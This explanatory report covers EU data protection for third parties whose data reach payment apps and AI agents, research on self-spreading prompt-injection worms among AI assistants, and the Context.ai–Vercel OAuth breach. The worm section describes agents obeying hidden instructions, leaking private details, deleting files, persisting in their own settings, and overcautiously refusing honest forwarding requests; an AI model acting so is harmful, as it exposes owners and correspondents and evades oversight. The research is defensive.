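The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires a legal basis for every use of personal data, and consent is one of six. Suppose Ben pays Ana €40 for a concert ticket, and Ana then connects a budgeting app to her bank account. PSD2, the EU's payment services directive, requires the bank to share the entry with the app. The app can process Ana's data because it needs the data to perform its contract with her. But it has no contract with Ben, and Ana can't consent for him, because the GDPR defines consent as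 a person's agreement to the use of data about themselves. PSD2 also requires Ana's "explicit consent", which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) distinguishes from consent under the GDPR and treats as part of her contract. This requirement ensures that Ana knows what data she is giving the app access to, but it doesn't affect Ben's rights.

The EDPB instead suggests legitimate interest, a legal basis that doesn't require anyone's permission. A company that needs the data for a lawful aim can rely on this basis unless the person's interests outweigh that aim. Here the aim is to give Ana the service she signed up for. Ben's reasonable expectations limit how the app can use his data, and the app must have safeguards to enforce those limits.

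One safeguard is to collect less data. In another of the EDPB's examples, a customer wants an overview of two months' spending and selects the amounts, dates and recipients' names. The app then doesn't request account numbers or payment descriptions. Some services may not need the silent party's identity.

### The limit on further use

The EDPB is much stricter about other uses. An app can't use Ben's data for marketing, or for anything else beyond Ana's service, unless EU or national law provides for it, as anti-money-laundering rules do. The GDPR often allows a new use that is compatible with the original one, but the EDPB rules this out for silent parties like Ben. He has no relationship with the app, can't expect further uses and may not know which company has his data. PSD2 also forbids the app from using account data for anything except the service the customer requested.

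In an earlier letter to a member of the European Parliament, which Pinsent Masons reported, the EDPB said that further use of Ben's data would require consent, which left open the possibility that the app could ask him for it. By 2020 the EDPB considered consent "legally not feasible", because the app would have to process Ben's data to ask him, and has no legal basis for doing so. This argument is slightly odd, since the app already holds some of his data lawfully. But the result is sensible, because otherwise every company with access to Ana's account could contact all her payees.

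The industry association DigitalEurope (2020) objected to the draft guidelines. It wanted companies to assess silent party data themselves, and warned that a narrow view of legitimate interest would rule out fraud detection and product improvement. The objection is fairly strong for fraud detection, because checking payments may protect Ben too, but weaker for product improvement, which could include training an AI model on what he wrote.

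### Sensitive data about someone else

The GDPR prohibits processing "special categories" of data unless an exception applies. These include data about health, religion, political opinions, sex life and trade union membership. A legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. The EDPB thinks the only exceptions payment services could use are explicit consent and a law that allows the processing for reasons of substantial public interest.

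Suppose Ana is the treasurer of a union branch and collects dues in her own account. Each payment shows that the payer belongs to the union. Ana can consent to the app learning about her own membership but not about anyone else's. The EDPB says the prohibition on processing such data applies unless there is an exception, and it suggests blocking certain data so that the app never receives them.

This might work for bank entries, which have separate fields for the amount, the name and the description. An email has no separate field for the sentence about a diagnosis, so an agent would have to read the message to find out that it was not allowed to. Applied literally, the prohibition would also cause problems for ordinary webmail, which stores many messages about people's health, and European regulators have not treated webmail as illegal. But a service that interprets a message and perhaps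 saves a summary has more to justify than one that only stores it.

### New payment rules

The EU is replacing PSD2 with a new directive, PSD3, and a Payment Services Regulation. Parliament and the Council of member states' governments reached a provisional agreement in November 2025 (DLA Piper, *PSD3 and PSR*, 2026). The Council adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026. Parliament still had to vote, so the new rules were not yet law (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). The regulation's measures will apply in stages between 18 and 21 months after publication (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, *Ue*).

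Payment companies will have to give customers a dashboard for managing other companies' access to their payment data, according to Linklaters' *PSD3 breakthrough EU legislators agree payments regulation reforms*. This should help customers who have forgotten which apps they connected. It also helps payees indirectly, because each connection a customer ends leaves one fewer company reading about the people that customer pays. But payees can't use a customer's dashboard to see which apps have access to the payments they receive, or to disconnect those apps.

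### Is the owner of an agent a controller?

PSD2 doesn't apply to mailboxes, so Ben can't rely on its ban on other uses when Ana connects an agent to her email. The agent's provider could therefore argue that improving its product is compatible with the purpose for which it received his messages. But the EDPB's other reasons apply equally to email. The provider has no relationship with Ben either, and he has no better way than a payee does of finding out which company has his messages.

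The GDPR places most duties on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf and has fewer duties. An AI agent can't be either. According to Inside Privacy's summary of Spanish guidance, an agent is a technical means of processing, and its autonomy doesn't shift responsibility away from whoever deploys it.

A private person can be a controller. If Ana tells an agent to find everyone who owes her money and send them reminders, she looks like one, because she decides the purpose and chooses the software that carries it out. The EU's Court of Justice held in the *Wirtschaftsakademie* case (2018) that merely using a social network does not make someone jointly responsible for what the network does with personal data. Ana could make a similar argument if all she did was press "Connect". That argument weakens the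 more she directs the agent towards information about particular people.

### The household exemption

Even if Ana decides why and how the agent uses Ben's data, the GDPR may not apply to her. It exempts a private person's "purely personal or household activity", and its introductory text gives correspondence and keeping addresses as examples. The Court of Justice set the limits of this exemption in three cases under an older directive that worded it almost identically.

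Bodil Lindqvist, a catechist in a Swedish parish, made web pages for people preparing for confirmation. The pages described her and 18 colleagues, and mentioned that one had injured her foot and was working half-time for medical reasons. In 2003 the European Court of Justice held that the exemption for personal or household activities did not cover publication on the internet, where an indefinite number of people could read the pages.

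František Ryneš put a camera on his house in the Czech Republic after several years of attacks on his family and home. The camera also filmed the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite, and its recordings helped the police identify two suspects, one of whom challenged the filming. In 2014 the EU Court of Justice held that the data protection exemption for purely personal or household activity did not apply, because the camera filmed a public space. The ruling didn't make the camera illegal, and the court noted that Ryneš could have a legitimate interest in protecting his family and property. The court also said that correspondence and address books fall within the exemption even when they incidentally concern other people's private lives.

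In the third case, from Finland, Jehovah's Witnesses took notes about the people they visited, including their religious beliefs and family circumstances, and passed some of the information to their congregations. The court held in 2018 that preaching from door to door went beyond the preachers' private sphere, so the exemption did not cover their notes.

An owner who uses an agent to sort family mail or arrange dinner with friends is probably exempt. The *Ryneš* judgment supports this, because the agent is helping with correspondence. A translator who uses one to answer clients is not exempt, because that is professional activity. Many people do both from one mailbox. The word "purely" suggests that client messages don't become exempt by sharing a mailbox with personal ones, but an agent searching the whole mailbox may not keep them apart.

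Under *Lindqvist*, an owner who asked an agent to post a friend's medical news on a public page would fall outside the household exemption. The outcome is less clear if the owner asked only to tell three relatives but the agent misread the request and posted the news publicly, because the owner meant to share it privately.

A user who connects the agent also passes other people's information to a company, much as the preachers passed information to their congregations. This alone probably doesn't end the exemption, because the GDPR's introductory text counts some social networking and other online activity as personal, and most of that activity also involves a company.

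### Why the exemption does not shield the provider

According to the same introductory text, the GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for personal or household activities. It can therefore apply to the provider of Ana's agent even when Ana herself is exempt. The Irish regulator, for example, treated WhatsApp as a controller of non-users' phone numbers that private users had uploaded.

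The provider's duties depend on its role. If it trains a model on Ben's emails, it is a controller for the training because it chose that purpose itself. If it only carries out Ana's instructions, it could argue that it is her processor. A processor must keep the data secure, but the controller is the one who must inform Ben and answer his requests, and Ana is exempt from those duties.

This could leave Ben without a warning after a breach. A controller must tell people, whether customers or correspondents, about a breach that is likely to put them at high risk, but a processor only has to tell the controller. The provider could therefore meet its duty by notifying Ana, and nothing in the GDPR would require her to tell Ben.

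Regulators could close this gap by treating the providers of consumer agents as controllers, which seems the better reading in most cases. The provider usually decides which permissions to request, what to store and for how long, while the owner can only accept the product or do without it. The Finnish case also supports a broad view of control. The court held that the religious community was a joint controller of the preachers' notes because it organised and encouraged the preaching, even if it never had access to the notes. An AI company that encourages people to connect their mailboxes, and then receives the contents, is more closely involved than the community was.

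### What correspondents should be told

The GDPR requires a controller that gets Ben's data from Ana to tell Ben who it is, what data it has, why it has them and what rights he has. It must do this within a reasonable period of up to a month, and no later than its first message to Ben if it uses the data to contact him, or the first disclosure if it plans to share them with someone else. Where the controller relies on legitimate interest, Ben can also object, and it must then stop processing his data unless it has compelling reasons to continue. This right gives him more power than Google's rules for developers do, but he can use it only if he knows about the company.

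A controller does not have to inform people individually if doing so would take disproportionate effort. It can publish the information instead, for example on its website. A provider would probably rely on this exception, since one mailbox may contain thousands of addresses. But it would only have to notify each person once. If five of Ben's correspondents used agents from the same provider, one notice to Ben could cover all five.

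To avoid notifying anyone twice, the provider would need a list of everyone it had notified, including many people who had never dealt with it. That starts to resemble the shadow profiles that social networks could build from uploaded contacts. Many recipients would also mistake an email from an unfamiliar AI company for phishing. Putting the notice in the first message an agent sends to each person would be less intrusive, but it wouldn't reach people whose mail the agent only reads.

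### Google Assistant users as joint controllers

*A Matter of (Joint) control?* (van Mil and Quintais, 2022) considers people who use Google Assistant in private life, where one might expect the household exemption to protect them. It concludes that these users will probably be joint controllers with Google and outside developers, at least for the collection and possible transmission of other people's data.

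The Court of Justice had divided responsibility similarly in *Fashion ID* (2019). An online shop that embedded Facebook's "Like" button was a joint controller for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did afterwards. By analogy, Ana could share responsibility for giving the provider access to Ben's messages, but not if the provider later decided to train on them.

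Joint controllers must agree on who carries out which duties, but Ben can exercise his rights against either. If both were responsible for the same damage, he could claim full compensation from Ana and leave her to recover the provider's share. She would be much easier to find than an attacker and perhaps easier to sue than an AI company abroad, but most people would hesitate to sue a friend.

Van Mil and Quintais doubt that this arrangement is desirable. They call the rules overreaching and difficult to apply, and see problems in dividing responsibility between joint controllers and in protecting people effectively. Two incidents they mention illustrate the difficulty. Journalists found that Amazon, Apple and Google had contractors listening to assistants' recordings without users' knowledge, so the users could not have told their guests about it. Security researchers found more than 1,000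 words that wrongly activated voice assistants, which could then record conversations nobody had meant to share.

Personal agents raise the same problem. Ana can't tell Ben how long the provider keeps his messages if she doesn't know, and she can't fix a model that misreads her requests. Making her responsible for everything would do little to protect Ben. But she can decline to connect the mailbox, or disconnect it when Ben asks, so it would also be wrong to treat her as having no control.

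### Moving a mailbox to a new service

The GDPR's right to data portability lets people take data they provided to one service and move it to another. Under Article 20, this right must not "adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others". In guidance from 2017, the group of regulators that preceded the EDPB applied this rule to webmail and bank accounts. A customer can move an account history that names other people, but the new service can't use those people's data for its own purposes, such as marketing to them. The regulators also recommended tools that let customers leave out other people's data.

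If Ana used this right to move her mailbox to an AI company, the rule would let the company search old messages for her but not advertise to Ben. The rule applies only to data moved under the right to portability, though. An agent that connects through an OAuth token may instead rely on Ana's approval and its contract with her. Ben's protection would then depend on the ordinary rules about legitimate interest.

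### What regulators said about agents in 2026

The UK's ICO published a report on agents in January 2026. Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* notes that the ICO did not intend it as guidance, so it gives the regulator's views but sets no new requirements. In the chapter *Data protection and privacy risks*, the ICO recognises that a personal assistant may need information about "third parties the user interacts with". It warns of "invisible processing", in which people don't know that an organisation is using their data and so can't exercise their rights. An organisation that gets personal data from a source other than the people it concerns must still inform them within a reasonable period.

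The ICO also doubts that the public has the knowledge or skills to maintain safeguards for their agents without help, so it emphasises that suppliers are responsible for making their products suitable before selling them. Doing so would help correspondents, because one supplier can change a default for millions of owners.

Spain's regulator, the AEPD, went further in February with its guidance, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). The agency warns organisations that an agent's logs may contain data about people who should never have been involved, and that letting an agent send email can endanger confidentiality. To check whether an employee is on an event's guest list, for example, an agent could ask the organiser about that one person instead of downloading everyone's details. A private owner could give an agent similarly narrow tasks, but the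 AEPD says its guidance does not address agents "in the domestic sphere". The agency notes that their use may also have legal implications.

The Dutch regulator issued a warning on 12 February about OpenClaw and similar open-source agents. According to PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open source AI agents as a Trojan horse*, it was concerned about data breaches, account takeovers and remote access by outsiders, because users give such agents full access to their computers, including email and files. Inside Privacy reports that the regulator considers organisations that deploy such agents fully accountable under the GDPR. Such a warning can persuade people not to install the software, but it doesn't settle which duties a private person has after installing it.

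These statements give private owners little guidance on where the household exemption ends, especially if they use one mailbox for friends and clients. They also don't settle whether an exempt owner's provider must contact correspondents after a breach. The uncertainty is greatest for people who run their own agents. The ICO assumes that most people will get agents from outside providers rather than create their own. But OpenClaw's owners can run the agent on their own computers and connect it to any AI model they choose. If the owner is exempt and the company behind the model says it only followed instructions, Ben may have no controller to complain to.

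## Experiments with worms that spread through AI assistants

Since 2024, researchers have built worms out of ordinary text that one AI assistant reads and copies into a message to another. Earlier email worms such as Melissa and ILOVEYOU were programs that people had to open.

### How text travels from one assistant to the next

An attacker emails Ana a message containing instructions for her mail assistant, perhaps hidden from her. The assistant stores the message with her other mail, and nothing happens until it searches that mail for help with a task, such as replying to Ben. If the search retrieves the attacker's message, the assistant's model reads the instructions. If the model follows them, it does some harm, such as adding private details to the reply, and copies the instructions into the reply. Ben's assistant stores the reply, and the same thing can happen when it helps him write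 to Carla.

The worm can fail to spread at several points. A spam filter may catch the first message, or the assistant may never retrieve it. The model may ignore the instructions, or follow them but copy the worm's text incorrectly. Ana may notice the strange text before she sends the reply. If Ben has no assistant, he can still receive other people's secrets but can't pass on the worm.

Researchers often call such attacks "zero-click" because nobody has to open an attachment or follow a link. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the software still has to store, retrieve and process the message automatically. These attacks can also spread by routes other than email. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of prompt injection attacks, includes a demonstration called AgentHopper that spread between AI coding assistants through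 shared code repositories.

### An early test with Enron's emails

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, tested a worm they named Morris II after one that spread across the internet in 1988. To avoid releasing it, they built their own simple mail assistant instead of attacking a real product. The assistant searched a mailbox for relevant messages and gave them to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to use in writing emails. The mailboxes held the worm and 100 emails from each of 20 employees of the energy company Enron.

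When the assistant gave the model 20 emails at a time, the worm succeeded in about one in five replies or expanded drafts. An attempt counted as a success if the assistant retrieved the worm and the model both copied it exactly and disclosed at least one private item. The worm succeeded less often when the assistant wrote new emails from only a subject line, because the assistant was less likely to retrieve it.

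How often the assistant retrieved the worm depended heavily on the worm's opening lines. When the assistant retrieved 70% of a mailbox at a time, it retrieved a worm that began with a description of Enron 77.1% of the time, but one that began with a generic greeting only 19.5% of the time. An attacker who knows what an organisation writes about can therefore make a worm more likely to spread inside it.

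Morris II sent the private information to whoever the owner was writing to, not to the attacker, so one correspondent might learn what another had told the owner in confidence. Some of the information was also wrong. In a version that collected email addresses, 26% of the addresses in the output did not appear in the emails when the model read ten emails at a time. The share was 37% when it read 100. Gemini often made up these addresses from the names of real employees.

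Cohen and colleagues also passed the worm along chains of 20 simulated employees. More than 90% of the copies still worked up to the eleventh step, and between 40% and 80% worked by the twentieth. But the researchers assumed that every assistant had retrieved the worm, which would not be guaranteed in a real chain.

Cohen and colleagues proposed a detector called the Virtual Donkey. Because a worm has to copy itself, the detector compares the model's draft with the emails the model has just read and warns the owner if they match too closely. In tests on Enron emails, it caught every worm and raised a false alarm on 1.5% of ordinary drafts. Someone who sends 30 emails a day would get a false alarm about every two days and might learn to ignore the warnings before a real worm arrived. The detector was less reliable on a collection of Hillary Clinton's emails, and Cohen and colleagues did not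 test it against attackers who adapt to it.

The models in this study are now old, so its success rates are weak evidence about current assistants. The copied text and the leaked details were also visible in the draft, so a person who read it before sending could have stopped the worm. There is no such check when an agent sends replies without asking.

### Where the next victims come from

Morris II could spread only when the owner wrote to someone. *ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, describes an attack on ChatGPT that took its next targets from the inbox. Radware first emailed hidden instructions to someone who had connected Gmail to ChatGPT. When that person next asked ChatGPT to do something with their mail, it read the message and followed the instructions to send addresses from the inbox to the attacker's server. The server then emailed the same instructions to each address.

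The copies came from the attacker rather than the owner's account, so the attack did not use the trust in a familiar sender that ILOVEYOU relied on. It needed that trust less, because an agent that searches an inbox also reads messages from strangers. ChatGPT did not need permission to send email, only read access and a way to pass data to an outside server. Removing an agent's ability to send, as Google has done on its public Gmail server, would therefore not have stopped the attack by itself. Shutting down the attacker's server would have stopped the spread, at least until the attacker set up another.

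Radware reported ZombieAgent to OpenAI on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days later. The Melissa virus had spread widely within three days, so a criminal who had found the flaw first would have had plenty of time to spread a worm. Radware showed that the technique worked but gave no figures for how many of the next recipients' agents would have followed the malicious instructions.

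Radware also found a way to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory through a shared file. ChatGPT would then leak information from later conversations as well, including anything the owner told it about a friend.

### Infecting the files an agent loads at startup

An instruction in the agent's own settings can work every time, without the agent having to find it in an old email. OpenClaw keeps its standing instructions in text files that it loads at the start of each session and can edit.

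In *ClawWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to spread a worm between AI agents through their settings. They ran unmodified OpenClaw agents on an isolated network, connected by simulated chat channels. An infected agent sent another agent a link to a web page, recommended an add-on, or gave it the worm's instructions directly. A trial counted as a success only if the second agent wrote the worm into its settings, carried out a harmful task after a restart and then passed the worm on.

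The worm succeeded in 64.5% of 1,800 trials, from 40% with the model Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. Each trial allowed up to three attempts, and the average success rate on the first attempt was about 47%. The worm succeeded most often through add-ons, at 81%. But the researchers had installed the malicious add-ons in advance, so these trials did not test whether OpenClaw's marketplace would have detected them. The researchers did not test Claude because of restrictions on using it from their location.

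Some agents protected their owners better than other people. Kimi-K2.5 often refused to run the harmful command after a restart, but it was more likely to follow the separate instruction to pass on the worm. It carried out the harmful task in 48% of trials and passed the worm on in 55%. Zhang and colleagues call such agents "asymptomatic carriers". Their owners would have little reason to look for a problem, as was true of people whose computers spread Klez under someone else's name.

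In a separate test of up to five steps, the worm travelled an average of 4.8 steps through add-ons, but only 3.0 when agents had to write out the instructions themselves. Language models tend to reword what they copy, and the instructions became vaguer and less commanding as they spread. This did not happen with Melissa, because a computer copies a file exactly.

Zhang and colleagues also projected that the worm could infect all of OpenClaw's roughly 40,000 active copies. Their model assumes that each agent contacts five others in every round and that no owner ever removes the worm. The second assumption guarantees the result, because if infected agents stay infected, the worm will eventually reach every copy, however slowly it spreads. The researchers acknowledge that it would spread more slowly in practice, because other messages in a busy chat compete for an agent's attention, people may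 notice the worm, and some owners use stricter settings.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied similar worms in agents modelled on OpenClaw. The researchers paired an infected agent with a clean one, let the two exchange messages, and then erased the conversation, so the worm could survive only in what an agent had saved to its files. Any newly infected agent then met other clean ones. To write the worms, the researchers had an AI model produce many variations and kept those that spread best. The finished worms made agents advertise a cryptocurrency, secretly mark the user's code, delete files or run a program from an unknown source.

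How often the worm spread depended on where an agent saved it. OpenClaw has an identity file, which describes the agent's character and loads at the start of every session. Agents that had saved the worm there infected the next agent in 55% of attempts on average. The figure was 17% for agents that had saved it in an ordinary workspace file, mostly because they never mentioned it to the next agent. For the worm to keep spreading, an infected agent would have to meet about two clean agents in the first case and about six in the second. Stopping agents from editing their own identity files would therefore keep the worm out of the file from which it spread best.

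Stealing secrets was harder than destroying files. A worm designed to steal secrets failed completely on Claude Haiku 4.5 but had some success on Gemini 3 Flash. In one episode, however, Haiku agents deleted a home directory that contained login credentials and a code project, according to The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026). On a real computer, such a directory might also hold the only copy of someone else's work.

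### Resistant models and a one-paragraph warning

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the worms even when the researchers put them in its identity file. It deleted the instructions and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. But GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as Claude Haiku 4.5, so an owner can't assume that a more capable model is safer.

The researchers gave agents a one-paragraph warning that self-spreading messages existed and that they should refuse any request to do something and pass the request on. In the main tests, this stopped the spread completely, even with a susceptible model. The researchers then spent 15 rounds developing worms specifically against warned copies of Claude Haiku 4.5. They tried more than 150, and none spread beyond the first agent it reached. Some warned agents even got the infected agent to remove the worm from its files.

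Papadopoulos and colleagues could not rule out that a more sophisticated attack would succeed. The warning might also make a cautious agent refuse an honest request to fill in a survey and forward it to colleagues. But it is far less of a nuisance than the Outlook warnings of 2000. A provider could add the warning for all its customers, so correspondents would not have to rely on every owner to add it.

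### Evidence from real use

The researchers looked for worms outside the laboratory on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They searched posts up to 18 March 2026 and found about 2,000 in which roughly 400 accounts tried to get other agents to adopt and spread a message. They found no clear case of a message spreading to one agent and then from that agent to another.

In the most prominent attempt, seven accounts asked agents to post in a particular forum and repeat the invitation. Their posts were so regular that one person probably controlled all seven accounts. Some other agents complied, but they too stopped posting soon after the seven accounts did. A mock religion called Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer after its main promoter slowed down, though people who took an interest in it may have helped spread it.

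These failures fit the group's experiment with a small imitation of Moltbook, where the methods that had produced successful worms for private conversations no longer worked. Agents were more suspicious of public posts, and unrelated posts diluted the worm's message. The researchers got moderate spread on Gemini 3 Flash only by adding a conventional program that overwrote the agent's identity file. An inbox lies between the two settings, because it is full of unrelated messages but many of them come from people the owner trusts.

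OpenAI found similar weaknesses in its own models. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), it discovered self-replicating prompt injections in June 2026 while using GPT-Red, an AI system that searches for attacks, to train GPT-5.6. The injections worked on GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 in tasks involving email, files and the workplace chat service Slack. In the simplest case, a hidden instruction made the agent copy the whole incoming email, including the instruction, into its reply. OpenAI had seen no sign of such attacks in real incidents. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) dates the disclosure to 25 September and reports that OpenAI is training future models to resist such attacks.

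No confirmed outbreak appears to have occurred among real users by early December 2026, although the most recent direct evidence is OpenAI's statement from September. OpenAI can monitor its own services, but nobody monitors all the agents that owners run themselves, and the Moltbook search covered only public posts. A small outbreak among agents that showed no symptoms could therefore have gone unnoticed.

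The lack of an outbreak may also be due more to attackers waiting than to good defences. In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, Miessler imagines an attacker who collects addresses for years and waits until most people have AI reading their mail. This is speculation, but waiting would make sense because such a worm can't spread until enough recipients have agents.

### How the conditions differ from 1999

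The Melissa email virus sent itself to 50 recipients at a time, so it grew if more than 2% of them opened the document. An AI worm can spread without anyone opening anything, but only if the recipient has an agent that reads the message, follows its instructions and passes it on. If an infected agent also sent 50 messages, 5% of the recipients had agents, and the worm took over 55% of those agents, each infection would cause about 1.4 new ones and the worm would spread. If only 1% of recipients had agents, each infection would cause about 0.3 new ones and the worm would die out.

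The 55% comes from agents exchanging messages in a laboratory and the other figures are invented, so this is not a forecast. But it shows why colleagues may be in more danger than friends. In a company where everyone has the same agent, each infected agent would need to send only two messages for the worm to grow, even if hardly anyone outside the company used agents.

Melissa could spread from any computer with suitable versions of Word and Outlook. The text of an AI worm may work on one model and fail on another, which slows the worm's spread when people use many different models. But copies of the same model have much the same weaknesses. Melissa's author also had no way to test it on thousands of office workers beforehand, while an attacker can practise on a model as often as necessary before sending anything, much as Papadopoulos and colleagues did.

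*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm, tested on a contained network, that used its own AI model to examine each computer and work out how to break in. Such a worm doesn't depend on the victim having an agent, so a warning in the agent's instructions would not stop it. Using a variety of models would also offer less protection than it does against worms that spread through AI assistants.

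Providers of hosted agents can do more to stop a text worm than Microsoft could in 2000. They can filter messages before the agent reads them, limit how many it sends, and update every customer's agent at once. Owners who run their own agents have to install updates themselves, and their correspondents remain at risk until they do.

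## The Context.ai and Vercel breach

In April 2026 Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps for developers, announced that an intruder had reached its internal systems. The intrusion began at Context.ai, a small company whose AI agents a Vercel employee had connected to a work Google account. The intruder apparently used a stolen OAuth token. Nobody has reported a worm or a prompt injection. Jaime Blasco of the security company Nudge Security, quoted in The Hacker News' *Vercel breach tied to Context AI hack* (2026), said that none of it "required a novel AI attack technique".

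### How the intruder got from Context.ai to Vercel

In June 2025, Context.ai released its AI Office Suite, a consumer product separate from the one it sells to businesses. According to the company's *Security Update* (2026), users could work with AI agents on presentations and spreadsheets, and let the agents act in their other apps.

The first step of the attack is the least certain. The security company Hudson Rock found that malware had infected a Context.ai employee's computer in February 2026 and copied logins for Google and several developer tools. The employee had been looking for cheats for the game Roblox, which often contain malware. The Record's *Cloud platform Vercel says company breached through third-party AI tool* dates the infection to 17 February. Context.ai's statement does not mention the infection, so its link to the later steps of the attack is plausible but unconfirmed.

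In March, Context.ai discovered an intruder in its Amazon cloud systems. It hired investigators, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and shut the consumer product down. It learned only in April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had "likely" taken some consumer users' tokens as well. Shutting down a server does not cancel stolen tokens. The user, the app's developer or Google has to revoke them, and these users had no warning until April that they should do so.

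Context.ai says the intruder appears to have used one of the tokens to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, which holds the company's mail, calendars and documents. In a security bulletin, Vercel (2026) reports that the intruder took over the employee's Google account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into internal systems where they could read secrets that customers had stored. Neither company has explained how a token, which allows only the actions in its scope, led to control of the whole account. Someone who can read a mailbox can often collect password-reset links from it, but it is only a guess that this happened here.

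### What the intruder could read

Vercel customers store the passwords and keys their programs need, such as those for a database or payment service, in "environment variables". They can mark a variable as sensitive so that nobody can read it back. The intruder read variables that customers had not marked as sensitive, but Vercel found no evidence that anyone had read the sensitive ones. Vercel, Microsoft, GitHub and two other companies confirmed that nobody had tampered with the software packages Vercel publishes. Tampering could have done far more damage, because developers download one of Vercel's products, Next.js, more than 9 million times a week, according to CyberScoop.

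Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said that the company encrypts all these variables in storage. Encryption made little difference because the intruder had reached systems that could decrypt the unmarked ones. According to Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026), new variables were unmarked by default, so customers who had not noticed the setting got the weaker protection. The day after disclosing the breach, Vercel announced that it would reverse the default.

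Vercel has not published the number of customers affected. It first reported a "limited subset", and a few days later added a "small number" of further accounts. It also found signs of a seemingly unrelated compromise in some customer accounts. The breach at Context.ai may have been wider. Vercel wrote that it potentially affected the app's "hundreds of users across many organizations", while Context.ai referred only to "some" of its consumer users.

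A seller on a criminal forum asked $2 million for what they said was Vercel's data. A sample included names, email addresses and activity records from 580 employee accounts, according to Computing's *Vercel breach linked to third-party tool as hackers claim data theft*. Vercel has not confirmed the figure. The seller used the name of a well-known hacking group, ShinyHunters, but the group denied involvement and a Google analyst thought the seller was probably an imposter.

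Customers may also have learned of the danger late. Both companies published their statements on 19 April, but one Vercel customer reported that OpenAI had warned them on 10 April about a leaked key they had stored only at Vercel. Trend Micro cautions that this is a single report and does not prove that Vercel knew of the breach by then. If the report is right, at least one key had already leaked nine days before Vercel told customers to replace theirs.

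### Where the two companies' accounts differ

The companies broadly agree on the sequence of events but emphasise different failures. Vercel traces the incident to "a third-party AI tool used by a Vercel employee" and doesn't discuss its own Google settings. Context.ai stresses that Vercel was not its customer. It says that at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, and that Vercel's settings appear to have allowed this.

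Each company emphasises what the other could have prevented, and both are partly right. Context.ai lost the tokens and took about a month to realise it. But Vercel's customers depended on Vercel to ensure that one compromised employee account could not expose their passwords, whatever app the employee had connected.

Accounts also differ on how the employee connected Context.ai. The security company OX Security thinks the connection began with Context.ai's browser extension, which Google removed from its store on 27 March. The extension asked for separate permission to read files in Google Drive. Context.ai mentions only the sign-up for the Office Suite.

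### The people who depended on the account

The employee was the only person known to have agreed to Context.ai's access, and that agreement covered work by AI agents but not a thief's use of the same token.

The employee's colleagues had presumably accepted that Vercel would manage their work accounts, but they had not thereby agreed to let the employee's AI tool read the messages, documents and calendar invitations they shared with the employee. Nor had any suppliers or job applicants who had written to the employee. Neither company has reported whether the intruder read the employee's mail, so these people can't tell whether their information was exposed.

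If Context.ai's account is right, Vercel had no contract with it. Vercel consented at most by leaving a setting open. Vercel's customers had agreed to store their passwords with Vercel, but they had no direct relationship with Context.ai. Some still had to act quickly, and OECD's *Vercel Breach via Compromised AI Tool Exposes Crypto Projects to Security Risks* (2026) reports that cryptocurrency developers replaced their keys.

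The breach could also harm the users of Vercel's customers. Suppose Ben buys shoes from an online shop that runs on Vercel, and the shop keeps its database password in an unmarked environment variable. An intruder with the password might be able to read Ben's address and order history. With a stolen key to the shop's email service, the intruder could send Ben a false refund notice from the shop's real domain. Ben agreed to the shop's terms at most, and may never have heard of Vercel or Context.ai. Neither company has reported such harm, but the shop may be the only one able to detect it. Trend Micro estimates that a single project commonly has 10 to 30 environment variables, so even a small number of affected customers could expose many other services.

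Vercel warned customers that deleting their accounts would not be enough, because a stolen password keeps working until someone replaces it. Customers could replace their passwords, but a colleague whose private message an intruder has read has no similar remedy.

### Whether the employee could grant this access

The employee was able to grant the access, since Google issued the token, but it is an open question whether the employee had the authority to do so. Companies don't usually let just any employee sign a contract that gives a new supplier access to internal mail and documents. It would be odd if an employee without that power could validly give the same access by pressing "Allow All".

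According to Averlon's *What the Vercel Context.ai incident means for you*, a company's Google administrator can block every outside app that the company has not reviewed. Averlon, which sells security products, says this setting alone would have stopped the Vercel employee from authorising the app. Context.ai might argue that an employer who leaves the setting open permits its employees to connect apps, and that a provider can't be expected to know the employer's internal rules.

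That argument is reasonable but incomplete. An open setting may be an oversight, and Vercel may have had a written rule against connecting such apps. Context.ai could also have noticed that someone was using a company account to sign up for a consumer product, and asked whether the employer had approved it. Providers have a reason not to ask, because they would lose some sign-ups.

The answer could affect how Vercel and Context.ai share the blame, but it matters less to everyone else. Even if Vercel had formally approved the app, neither it nor the employee could have consented for a job applicant whose CV was in the mailbox. But the GDPR protects people better when they write to a work account than to a friend's private one, because the household exemption does not cover an employer. The employer would normally have to warn them of a high-risk breach.

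Trend Micro recommends that companies treat every connected app as a supplier by reviewing it and rechecking it periodically. Reviews take time, and impatient employees may forward work to private accounts that the employer can't see. But an administrator who reviews an app once can limit its permissions for the whole company, which colleagues can't do themselves.

### What intruders do with a hijacked account

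The intruder seems to have wanted Vercel's systems, and neither company has reported forged messages to the employee's contacts. Two older studies suggest that intruders often target an account holder's contacts next. Both cover accounts that people ran themselves, before personal agents were common.

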